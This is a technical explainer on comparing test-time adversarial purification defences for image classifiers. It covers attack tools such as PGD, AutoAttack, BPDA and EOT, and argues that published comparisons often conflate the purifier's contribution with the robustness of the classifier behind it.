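# Comparing Test-Time Adversarial Defences Fairly: Controlling for the Robustness of the Classifier

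## Background: adversarial examples, purifiers and the classifier behind them

A test-time adversarial defence protects an image classifier at the moment of prediction, usually by cleaning the image before the classifier receives it. Researchers score a defence by attacking it and counting how many test images still get the right label. The score therefore measures the cleaning step and the classifier together. Research groups use different classifiers. Some resist attacks well on their own and others hardly at all, so it is difficult to tell from published scores which cleaning method works best.

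### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Neural networks that label ordinary photographs with high accuracy can mislabel images that someone has deliberately altered by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some distance measure and that the classifier labels wrongly.

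The usual distance is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel value. A budget of ε means no value may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once. Image files store each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. An ε of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows a shift of up to eight steps on the original scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. An image from CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colours, so the attacker chooses a shift for each of 3,072 values.

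*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, fixes the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in a thousand classes. Researchers settled on small values like these so that the change doesn't alter the image's correct label.

### Why a measured robust accuracy errs on one side

A robust classifier f should do well even on the worst perturbation within the budget. Formally, it should have a low adversarial risk:

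R(f) = E [ max L(f(x + δ), y) ], with the maximum over all δ such that ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Here x is an image with correct label y, E is the expectation over the data, δ is the perturbation and L is a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. If L is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, one minus this risk is the robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the classifier labels correctly.

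Nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a network of realistic size. The problem is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, as Croce and colleagues note, so evaluators run an attack and see what it finds. An attack that searches badly will miss perturbations that exist, and every image on which it fails goes down as one the defence got right. The measured figure can thus sit above the true robust accuracy but not below it, apart from sampling noise. (Certification methods give bounds from the other side, often very loose ones.)

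A network's measured accuracy under attack can vary widely with how the adversarial images are computed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images and 86.0% on adversarial images computed against a normally trained version of the same network. When the images were computed against the network itself, accuracy fell to 56.1% with one gradient step, 50.0% with seven and 45.8% with twenty.

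### Changing the classifier or cleaning the image

That network came from adversarial training, the first of two broad families of defence. For every batch of training images, Mądry and colleagues search for perturbations that raise the loss, then update the weights of f so that it labels the perturbed images correctly. The trained classifier needs no separate defence in front of it.

Robust classifiers are less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gathered the 98 models on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget and found that they averaged 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. The most robust model reached 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower than that of standard classifiers, which are trained on clean images only, with the same or a closely related architecture. However, a standard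 classifier's robust accuracy is near zero under a strong attack.

The second family leaves f as it is and places a purifier g in front of it, so that the prediction for an image x is f(g(x)). The purifier and classifier together form the defended system, and the same classifier alone is the static model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, give the main attraction of this approach, which is that a purifier trained independently of the classifier and attack can protect an existing classifier without retraining it, even against unforeseen kinds of perturbation. Most adversarial training, by contrast, protects only against the kind of attack used in training. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, also describe test-time defences that adjust the model's own parameters or internal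 activations for each input.

### How the main purifiers work

Some purifiers take gradient steps on the input, much as an attacker would, but in the opposite direction. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, first run the classifier to obtain its predicted label ŷ and then adjust the image so that the classifier's confidence in ŷ goes up. Starting from a correction of γ₀ = 0, they repeat

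γₖ₊₁ = γₖ − η · sign ∇L(f(x + γₖ), ŷ),

with two steps of size η = 0.15 by default, and classify x + γ. The method needs no training. It does use the gradients of f, so anyone who changes the classifier changes the purifier too. Other purifiers of this type descend a different objective, such as the output of a separate network trained to tell perturbed images from clean ones.

A trained denoiser is a separate network that cleans the image. It can be trained to minimise the pixel difference between its output and the clean image, but even a tiny pixel difference can grow large as it passes through the classifier's layers. *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017) therefore trains its denoiser, HGD, to minimise the difference between the classifier's top-level outputs on the original image and on the denoised adversarial image. HGD's training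 therefore also makes it dependent on a particular classifier.

Diffusion purifiers use a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, the method of Nie and colleagues, first blends the attacked image xₐ with random Gaussian noise z:

x(t) = √a(t) · xₐ + √(1 − a(t)) · z,

where a(t) shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t grows. It then runs the diffusion model from time t back to zero and hands the result to a standard classifier. The idea is that noise drowns the perturbation, and Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images do move closer together as the noise increases. Too much noise drowns the pictured object as well, and the purified image may then show something else, so t has to be a compromise. *TARO* (2026) combines this idea with test-time optimisation: it adjusts the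 input using the diffusion model's denoising at several noise levels.

Defences for CLIP, a model that labels an image by finding the text description that matches it best, also divide into training-time and test-time methods. In *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, Fu and Zhang (2026) write the attack as the same maximisation over δ and sort the defences into those that fine-tune CLIP on adversarial examples, those that adapt parameters such as its prompts at test time, and those that alter only the input or its internal representation. Without a defence, CLIP's accuracy on Food101, a dataset of photographed dishes, drops from 83.9% to 0.7% under an attack with a budget of only 1/255.

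### The attacker's tools

Most attacks build on projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats the step

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + η · sign ∇L(f(xₜ), y) ),

which moves every pixel value by η in whichever direction raises the loss; Π then clips the result back into the budget. PGD has known weak points. The outcome depends heavily on the step size η, and the usual cross-entropy loss can fail outright: when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient rounds to zero and the attack stalls.

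In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) fix both faults. Their APGD attack starts with large steps and checks at intervals whether the loss is still increasing. If progress has slowed, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. They also add a loss that does not change when the network's outputs are rescaled. Their AutoAttack package runs two versions of APGD, then FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and then Square, which uses the classifier's output scores but no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. They tested more than 50 published models with a version of the package that needs slightly more computation, and for all but one it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, often by more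 than 10%.

AutoAttack suits static models. When Croce and colleagues built RobustBench around it, they excluded defences that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation loop at prediction time, because they knew of no standard attack that worked reliably on these. Many purifiers have at least one of these properties, so researchers have had to design their own evaluations for them. As a result, two purifiers have often been tested against different attacks as well as with different classifiers.

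The problem with such defences is that they produce obfuscated gradients, so a gradient attack has no useful direction to follow even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms. Gradients shatter when a step has no derivative or is numerically unstable, become stochastic when the defence is random, and vanish or explode when the computation is very long, as in a purifier with many iterations. Of nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, seven relied on one of these effects. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially.

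They did it partly with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). The attacker runs the image through the real purifier but replaces the purifier with a simpler function when computing the gradient. Since a purifier returns roughly the image it received, the identity function often works, and the gradient of f(g(x)) becomes the gradient of f at the purified image g(x). The gradient is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter little over many steps. PixelDefend, an early purifier, uses a generative model to move each image to a more probable one nearby. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a standard classifier was 46%, which BPDA reduced to 9%.

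The tool for handling randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). It comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), which used it to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints. Against a random purifier, the attacker sends the same image through many times and averages the gradients, so that the perturbation works across the purifier's random draws. Attackers can use the two tools together, as *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does against a defence that randomly masks an image and then reconstructs it.

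Diffusion purifiers have a true gradient, but computing it naively requires storing every denoising step in memory. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) presents a way to compute exact gradients with memory use that does not grow with the number of steps. It also notes that diffusion defences proved substantially less robust when stronger attacks replaced the early ones.

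Other attacks need no gradient of the defended system. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations on one model, often the static model, and tries them on another. This takes little compute, but it is a weak test on its own because the attacker ignores the defence. HGD's original evaluation used only transfer attacks. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran unmodified PGD through HGD's denoiser and classifier together, and accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at 4/255.

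Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The best-known example here is *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020), which picks a direction that moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount and measures how far the image must move in that direction before its label changes. It then reverses the direction for blocks of pixels and keeps each reversal that shortens the distance. Obfuscated gradients don't hinder this search because it uses no gradients. On some defences, RayS produced robust accuracies as much as 28% below those from PGD, even though PGD has full access to the model. Athalye and colleagues treat such a result as a warning sign of obfuscation, because an attack with more information ought to do at least as well.

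An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system and is designed with knowledge of how the defence works. It may use any of these tools, and the right combination depends on the defence.

### Two purifiers, two classifiers

Even with a perfect attack, an evaluation would still have to account for the classifier's own robustness. When Athalye and colleagues put PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier, the combination was no more robust than the classifier alone.

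Recent papers vary in how far they control for differences between the systems they compare. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) places every purifier in front of the same non-robust ResNet-50, a common image classifier, so that only the purifier varies. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a randomised network, compared with 71.29% for the best earlier defence it lists. The paper calls this comparison contextual because the methods differ in architecture, test-time computation and attack details, but it still claims an improvement of 5.34 points.

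Suppose, with invented figures, that one group reports a robust accuracy of 70% for its purifier and another reports 60% for a different one, both on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first group used an adversarially trained classifier with a robust accuracy of 66% alone, and the second used a standard classifier with a robust accuracy of zero. If both attacks were equally strong, the first defended system is more robust than the second. The order reverses when the purifiers are ranked by gain over the static model, which is the robust accuracy of the defended system minus that of its static model, each under the strongest attack available. The first purifier gains 4 points and the second gains 60. These gains don't establish that the second purifier is better, because it was not tested with the first classifier, where it could have gained at most 34 points.

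## How the classifier's robustness enters the defence's score

Ranking purifiers by their gain over the static model makes comparisons across classifiers fairer. But the gain still depends on the classifier as well as the purifier, so changing the classifier can reverse the ranking of two purifiers.

### The gain over the static model

With RA for robust accuracy and f∘g for the defended system, the gain is

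gain(f, g) = RA(f∘g) − RA(f).

When two purifiers share a classifier, RA(f) cancels, so the difference between their gains equals the difference between their scores. Both measures then rank the purifiers the same way, and the gain only adds whether each purifier improved on the classifier alone. When the classifiers differ, RA(f) does not cancel, and the two measures can rank the purifiers differently.

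Robust accuracy is measured with attacks, which can overestimate it both with and without the defence, so the measured gain can be too large or too small. It is more likely to be too large, because purifiers are usually harder to attack than static models.

With a random purifier, the same image can get different labels on different runs. *Stochastic Security* (2020) therefore defines the defended classifier as an average over the purifier's random draws, F(x) = E[f(g(x))]. It argues that evaluators should average over enough draws to approximate F closely before they count an attack as successful. Otherwise, one unlucky draw could be mistaken for a successful attack.

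The figures in this example are invented. Classifier S is a standard classifier with 95% clean and 0% robust accuracy. Classifier A is adversarially trained, with 88% clean and 60% robust accuracy. Two purifiers, P and Q, each run in front of both classifiers, and every attack is as strong as possible.

| | Robust accuracy with S | Robust accuracy with A |
|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 0% | 60% |
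| Purifier P | 45% (gain 45) | 58% (gain −2) |
| Purifier Q | 10% (gain 10) | 62% (gain 2) |

Suppose one paper reports 45% for purifier P with classifier S, and another reports 62% for purifier Q with classifier A. A table of these scores would show Q ahead by 17 points. But P leads by 35 points when both purifiers are used with S, and Q leads by 4 when both are used with A. Listing gains instead of scores doesn't help. P gains 45 points on S and Q gains 2 on A, so P would appear to be 43 points ahead, although it slightly lowers A's score.

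How many of the 17 points came from the classifier depends on which component is replaced first. Replacing P with Q on S lowers the score by 35 points, and then replacing S with A raises it by 52. In the other order, replacing S with A behind P adds 13 points, and then replacing P with Q adds 4. If the contributions of purifier and classifier simply added up, the order would not matter and any classifier would give the same ranking of purifiers.

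A ranking of purifiers may therefore hold for only one classifier. P is the better choice for protecting an existing standard classifier. For someone who can choose both parts and wants the highest robust accuracy, Q with A is the better choice, though A alone would come within 2 points of that accuracy without running a purifier.

### Rescued images and broken images

The gain is a difference between two kinds of change. Say that a system holds on an image if it gives the right label under every perturbation within the budget. Then

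gain(f, g) = Pr[f fails and f∘g holds] − Pr[f holds and f∘g fails].

The first term is the share of images that the purifier rescues, and the second is the share that it breaks. S fails on every attacked image, so the purifier has nothing to break and its gain cannot be negative. Because of this floor effect, a purifier that would harm a robust classifier shows a gain of zero at worst on S.

A purifier in front of A can break up to 60% of the images and rescue up to 40%. A misclassifies 12% of the images even without an attack, so the purifier can realistically rescue at most 28% unless it also corrects those mistakes. On S the corresponding limit is 95%. P's gain of −2 on A could mean that it rescued 10% of the images and broke 12%, or that it rescued none and broke 2%. We would need per-image results to know which.

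P's gain is therefore smaller on A partly because A leaves less room for improvement. Dividing each gain by the available room would correct for this, but P would still gain 47% of the available points on S and lose points on A.

### Strong and weak attacks distort in opposite directions

Under a strong attack, a robust classifier makes the purifier in front of it look more effective than it is. A purifier that returned every image unchanged would score 60% with A and 0% with S. The 60% would come entirely from A's adversarial training, so it would be wrong to credit the purifier with it.

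Under a weak attack, the advantage reverses. If an attack rarely succeeds, the score is close to the defended system's clean accuracy, and adversarially trained classifiers have lower clean accuracy. With a purifier that does not change predictions on clean inputs, S would score close to 95% and A close to 88%, so the group that chose the more robust classifier would appear to have the worse defence.

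Differences of this size occur in practice. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) report 94.78% clean accuracy for a standard WideResNet-28-10, a common CIFAR-10 classifier, and 88.25% for one adversarially trained with AWP. They tested purifiers in front of the standard classifier using non-adaptive attacks, which ignore the purifier. DiffPure scored 88.15% on clean images and 87.29% under AutoAttack. Their own purifier, MAEP, which restores images with a masked autoencoder, scored 92.30% and 88.73%. MAEP's score under attack is higher than the AWP classifier's clean accuracy, so a purifier that left that classifier's clean predictions unchanged could not have matched it, however well it resisted attack.

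A system's true robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes, Chen and Lu measured 76.91% accuracy under AutoAttack for a purifier called DISCO but only 69.78% on clean images, so 76.91% cannot be its worst-case accuracy. They suggest that DISCO does less well on clean images because it mainly learns to map attacked images back to clean ones.

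The distortion changes sign somewhere between a weak attack and a strong one, so no fixed adjustment for adversarial training would correct the published scores.

### Why the classifier's own robustness is not a floor

A defended system can be less robust than its classifier f. If f is robust at an image x, it gives the right label everywhere within ε of x, but it may mislabel images further away. In a defended system, f receives g(x + δ), which may be further than ε from x.

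HD, one of the purifiers that Croce and colleagues tested, shows how this can happen. It takes 20 gradient steps that reduce the classifier's confidence in its first answer. The idea is that wrongly labelled images have stronger gradients, so they lose their label easily while correctly labelled images hardly change. HD and the attacker may each change every pixel value by up to 8/255, so the image that reaches f can be up to 16/255 away from the original, twice the distance that f's measured robustness covers. Croce and colleagues point out that HD can turn a correct label into a wrong one, and is more likely to do so near the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes. An unsuccessful attack on f tends to leave the image near that boundary, so a perturbation that fails against f alone may still defeat the defended system.

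A trained purifier is itself a neural network, and an attacker can target it directly. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, call the resulting loss of robustness the robustness degradation effect. They tested a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained with TRADES. On its own, the classifier had 44.10% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. When they put a trained purifier in front of it and gave the attacker full access to both, robust accuracy fell to 16.35% with APE-G, 17.36% with HGD and 18.51% with NRP.

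The purifier appears to do damage by adding to the disturbance it is meant to remove. In an example with an adaptive PGD attack, the average ℓ1 distance between the attacked images and the originals (the sum of the changes to all pixel values) rose from 7.51 before purification to 18.68 after it. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to training, since developers usually train such purifiers on attacks computed against the classifier alone. Their own purifier, JATP, which they trained on attacks against the whole system, reached 43.25%. This removes nearly all of the damage but still leaves the system slightly below the classifier by itself.

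### Why a purifier works differently with different classifiers

A purifier's gain changes with the classifier partly because room for improvement is limited. Some purifiers, such as HD and Anti-Adversary (Alfarra et al.), also use the classifier's own gradients, so the purifier itself changes whenever the classifier does.

Standard and robust classifiers have different kinds of gradients. Adjusting an image's pixels to raise a standard network's score for some class generally produces a grainy version of the original, whereas the same procedure on an adversarially trained network produces an image that looks like the class. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that the procedure also produces class-like images with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by averaging its predictions over noisy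 copies of the image. They take this as support for the idea that robust classifiers in general have such gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result that a standard classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. A gradient-based purifier would therefore probably add or strengthen features of some class on A, while its edits on S may have little to do with the pictured object.

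Some purifiers depend on the classifier less directly. AID-purifier, also in Croce and colleagues' study, relies on a detector network that takes the classifier's internal activations as input. Developers can also fit a purifier to one classifier during training and then use it with another. *AMRM-Pure* (2026), for instance, fine-tunes its purifier with one WideResNet and reports that the purifier transfers well to a larger WideResNet and a ResNet-50.

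Even a purifier that does not use the classifier produces images unlike those the classifier was trained on. Chen and Lu attribute this to a difference in training. Developers of classifiers routinely vary the colours of training images, rotate them or blend them together, so that the classifier works on more varied images. Developers of diffusion models avoid such changes because they want natural-looking output. A diffusion purifier therefore moves an unusual image towards the nearest typical one, which may not suit the classifier.

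Purification alters images substantially. Chen and Lu compared purified ImageNet images with the originals using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical images. DiffPure scored 0.73 and MAEP 0.93. When they recoloured ImageNet, the diffusion purifiers lost about twice as much accuracy as MAEP. They did not vary how the classifier was trained, but their explanation implies that two classifiers with equal clean accuracy could respond quite differently to the same purifier, depending on how varied their training images were.

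### Purifiers that only raise the classifier's confidence

If a purifier only raises f's confidence in the label it already predicts, the gain is zero with every classifier. Croce and colleagues make this argument about Anti-Adversary.

Suppose that f gives g(x) the same label as x for every possible input x, including attacked images. Then for any image x and any perturbation δ, the defended system f∘g gives x + δ the same label as f alone would. The two systems therefore have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial examples, so RA(f∘g) = RA(f).

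Anti-Adversary meets this condition almost perfectly. If f gives its chosen label a probability above one half, any increase in that probability keeps the label on top. Below one half, another label could in principle overtake it, and a large gradient step could overshoot. Croce and colleagues saw the label change in rare cases because of numerical inaccuracies, but these changes disappeared when they made the purifier's steps smaller.

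Alfarra and colleagues note that images which f labels correctly stay correct under the defence, so the defended system is at least as robust as f. They also note that an attacker who knows the defence can compute a perturbation that fools f, and that it will fool the defended system too, so the system can be no more robust than f. They present the result as a lower bound on worst-case robustness, but the two observations together imply that the defence's worst-case gain in robustness over f is exactly zero.

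Any measured gain must then come from an attack that failed to find existing adversarial examples. Croce and colleagues explain that this happens because the purifier makes f highly confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and causes numerical trouble for PGD and Square. When they used RayS, which avoids this trouble, they measured the same robust accuracy with and without the purifier.

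Alfarra and colleagues also prove a theorem that supports their method and doesn't contradict any of this. It concerns SimBA, an attack without access to gradients. SimBA tries a small step in a random direction and the same step in reverse, and keeps whichever raises the loss more. The theorem assumes a smooth loss, no limit on the total perturbation, and a purifier that takes a single step along the same direction as the attacker. If the purifier's step is at least as long as the attacker's, SimBA never succeeds. If it is shorter, SimBA needs more queries than it would against f alone.

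The theorem concerns how long one attack has to search for an adversarial example, while the decision-boundary argument concerns whether one exists. Alfarra and colleagues consider attackers without inside access the more realistic threat, since commercial services often reveal only a model's outputs. Requiring extra queries from such an attacker is of some use, but much less if the attacker can obtain f or a similar model and transfer perturbations from it. In either case, the extra queries don't change the true robust accuracy.

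The argument does not extend to purifiers that can change the label. HD, trained denoisers and diffusion purifiers all change it on some inputs, and they can move the decision boundary in a helpful or harmful direction.

### Classifiers that learn to ignore the purifier

Random purifiers change labels, often too many, because a standard classifier may do badly on blurred, rotated or noisy images. Developers usually respond by fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this training removes the protection the transformation gave.

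They call a classifier invariant to a random transformation t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every input x and every random draw of t,

where f(x) here stands for the predicted label. If the condition holds exactly, attacking the defended system is the same as attacking f, and the gain is again zero. The score can still be high. With an adversarially trained f it would equal RA(f), all of it owed to the classifier. *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary by the same researchers, gives the intuition that a model which learns to recognise transformed images well is learning to disregard the transformation.

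Exact invariance is an extreme case, so Gao and colleagues work out what happens as invariance increases in a problem with a single input number, x. The two classes, y = −1 and y = +1, are equally common, and x follows a normal distribution with mean y and variance 1. The best classifier predicts the sign of x. An attacker may shift x by up to ε = 1. The defence adds a random number θ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, to the input before classification.

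At first the classifier is not adjusted for the shift and does worse on clean inputs. Its developers then move its decision boundary from 0 to 1 to compensate for the average of θ. Finally, they take a majority vote over many random draws of θ. For a given x, the sum x + θ − 1 is positive more often than negative exactly when x is positive, so the vote restores the original classifier.

Gao and colleagues calculate robust accuracy by dividing by the number of inputs that the system labels correctly before the attack, whereas the usual measure divides by all inputs. The table gives both measures, and the last column is calculated from their formulas.

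| Stage | Clean accuracy | Robust, as a share of correctly labelled inputs | Robust, as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Boundary moved to 1 | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

Their theorem generalises the middle columns. Invariance is defined as the probability that the defended and undefended classifiers agree. As the boundary moves towards 1, invariance strictly increases and robust accuracy, as they define it, strictly decreases. Majority voting then brings invariance to its highest value and robust accuracy to its lowest. The proof assumes the additive shift, a classifier that adapts only by moving its boundary and voting, and the values given above for ε and the distribution of θ.

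The last column shows that robust accuracy, as a share of all inputs, is 50% wherever the boundary lies, so the random shift did not protect the classifier in the usual sense. It made the classifier wrong on more clean inputs, which then dropped out of the calculation. The tie at 50% does not hold at other budgets. With ε = 0.5, the same formulas give robust accuracy of 69.1% of all inputs for the undefended classifier and 60.9% for the unprepared defended one, so the shift does harm. Gao and colleagues similarly say that the apparent robustness of these defences results from errors the defences introduce.

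In one experiment, Gao and colleagues tested BaRT, a defence that applies several random transformations in random order. They put a version with up to six transformations in front of a ResNet-34 and tested it on a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 8/255, running the same attack before and after fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. Fine-tuning brought clean accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for their claim, because an attack that succeeds almost every time leaves almost no robust accuracy under either definition.

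The results with Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10, in the appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, are harder to interpret. With noise of standard deviation 0.25, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy from 14.7% to 77.9%. It also raised the success rate of an attack meant to produce one particular wrong label from 1.1% to 29.5%. The increase in attack success agrees with the theorem. But before fine-tuning, robust accuracy could not have exceeded the clean accuracy of 14.7%, however rarely the attack produced the chosen label, so fine-tuning may well have increased robust accuracy as a share of all images.

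The experiments give another reason to ask how the classifier was trained when comparing purifiers. A purifier tested with a classifier fine-tuned on its output is not directly comparable to one tested with an off-the-shelf classifier. Fine-tuning can also change the classifier's own robustness, so the right static model is the fine-tuned classifier running alone. Subtracting the original classifier's score instead would credit the purifier with any robustness the classifier gained from fine-tuning.

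The invariance argument is least certain for diffusion purifiers. Gao and colleagues expect it to apply to DiffPure because adding noise lowers invariance and removing the noise restores it, so a perfect restoration would leave no gain. They did not test this, because attacking a single batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware. Their condition also covers every input, including attacked ones, so a restoration that satisfied it would have to preserve the effect of the attacker's perturbation. A diffusion purifier aims to remove the perturbation and keep the picture. If it succeeds, f(g(x)) = f(x) on clean images but not on attacked ones, and the gain can be positive. Gao and colleagues allow for this when they recommend that future defences vary their predictions only on adversarial inputs. Neither their theorem nor the decision-boundary argument can determine whether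 an attacker can still find perturbations that survive purification.

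## Published comparison tables that mix classifiers

Most published rankings of purifiers come from papers that propose a new one. The researchers list their own defended system in a table beside earlier ones, often copying the earlier scores from the original papers. This evidence is observational because each group picked its own classifier, attack and test images, so the rows differ in more than the purifier. Such a table can show that a complete system reached a certain score under a certain attack. It can also rank complete systems if they all faced the same attack and it was strong enough. Readers can't work out how much the purifier contributed to a score unless the table also gives the static model's score.

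### One adversarially trained row among standard classifiers

*Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) proposes a diffusion purifier that pushes an image beyond its clean version, in the direction opposite to an attack. The paper compares it with earlier defences on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, using non-adaptive attacks. The four rows below are from that comparison, all under AutoAttack. The last column comes from the paper's text and from the original paper on Anti-Adversary.

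| System | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | What the attack targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | AWP | 88.25% | 60.05% | The classifier, which is the whole system |
| Anti-Adversary | AWP | 88.25% | 79.21% | Purifier and classifier together |
| DiffPure | Standard | 88.15% | 87.71% | The classifier alone |
| Yeh and colleagues' purifier | Standard | 90.46% | 89.06% | The classifier alone |

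The caption names one classifier for the whole table, WideResNet-28-10, but the adversarially trained AWP network has the same architecture, so the caption doesn't show which results used it. Yeh and colleagues state only in the running text that the Anti-Adversary result used AWP and that they used a normally trained classifier for everything else.

Even that note doesn't cover every row. The table includes a copied clean accuracy of 96.93% and robust accuracy of 63.10% for SOAP, a purifier from *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021). SOAP trains its classifier jointly on classification and a second task that needs no labels, and the purifier later uses the second task to repair images. The undefended classifier in the table has 94.78% clean accuracy, so SOAP's higher figure also suggests a different classifier.

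A second problem with the Anti-Adversary row is that its 79.21% isn't a non-adaptive result. Alfarra and colleagues obtained it by giving AutoAttack full access to both the purifier and AWP. They measured 60.53% for AWP alone, which makes the apparent gain 18.68 points. FAB, one of AutoAttack's components, reduced accuracy to 60.98% on AWP alone but only to 87.06% on the defended system. That is barely below the clean accuracy, so FAB had almost no effect on the defended system.

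The row should show about 60.5% under the non-adaptive attack that the table is supposed to use, because Anti-Adversary keeps AWP's label on nearly every image, whether or not the image has been attacked. Later re-evaluations also found no real gain.

For DiffPure, the error is probably in the opposite direction. Its 87.71% comes from an attacker who ignored the purifier, and Yeh and colleagues measured much lower accuracy when they attacked the whole system. AWP alone has no purifier, so its 60.05% comes from an attacker with full knowledge of the defence. The gap of nearly 28 points is not evidence that purification beats adversarial training, because the attacker had only partial knowledge of DiffPure but full knowledge of AWP.

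The two diffusion purifiers in the table are too close to rank, because they are only 1.35 points apart and the reported spreads across random subsets of 64 images are ±2.12 and ±2.62.

### What a column on classifier training leaves out

*ZeroPur* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) presents a purifier that needs no training of its own. It takes gradient steps that bring the classifier's internal representation of an image closer to that of a blurred copy. It then pushes the image further in the same direction, with a penalty that limits the overall change. A revised version of the paper compares ZeroPur with earlier defences under AutoAttack. Columns headed "Require Training" show whether each method involves training a generative model ("Ext"), an auxiliary network ("Aux") or the classifier ("Cls").

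Three of the earlier defences have a cross under "Cls". The original papers show that all three scores came from adversarially trained classifiers.

The first, from Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021) in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, is a purifier that adjusts an image until cropped and recoloured copies of it have similar features, as copies of a clean image do. Every classifier in their study was adversarially trained. The second, from Kulkarni and Weng (2024) in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, leaves the image unchanged and runs the classifier twice. The second run keeps only the neurons that matter most for the class predicted on the first. The score in the ZeroPur comparison is for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 called DAJAT.

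The third is AID-Purifier (Hwang, Lee and Rhee, 2021). Its listed accuracies, 82.22% clean and 56.63% robust, match a row in the paper's appendix for a TRADES-trained network with two purifiers in front of it, AID-Purifier and NRP. The robust figure is the worst result from four attacks, none of which is AutoAttack.

The table below compares the CIFAR-10 scores listed by Liu and colleagues with figures from the original papers. The gain is the lowest defended score in the original results table minus the static model's lowest score in the same table.

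| Defence | Classifier | Static model | Score in the ZeroPur comparison | Lowest defended score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | RO, ResNet-18 | 48.95% | 58.20% | 53.48% | 4.53 |
| Mao and colleagues | AWP, WideResNet-28-10 | 60.58% | 67.15% | 61.90% | 1.32 |
| Kulkarni and Weng | DAJAT, ResNet-18 | 52.45% | 54.53% | 53.34% | 0.89 |
| Hwang and colleagues, with NRP | TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | 55.32% | 56.63% | 56.63% | 1.31 |

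The classifier alone, without a test-time defence, achieves most of each score. The gains from adding a defence are only as reliable as the attacks used in the original papers, and later re-evaluations found some of these gains to be even smaller.

The two defended scores for Mao and colleagues differ because AutoAttack, the strongest attack on their static models, was the weakest on the defended system. They computed all these attacks on the static model, then applied the resulting images to the defended system. As Croce and colleagues explain, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so the purifier receives an easy clean image instead of one pushed close to the decision boundary. The lower figures in the table come from an attack by Carlini and Wagner, which reduces the score of the correct class relative to the next best.

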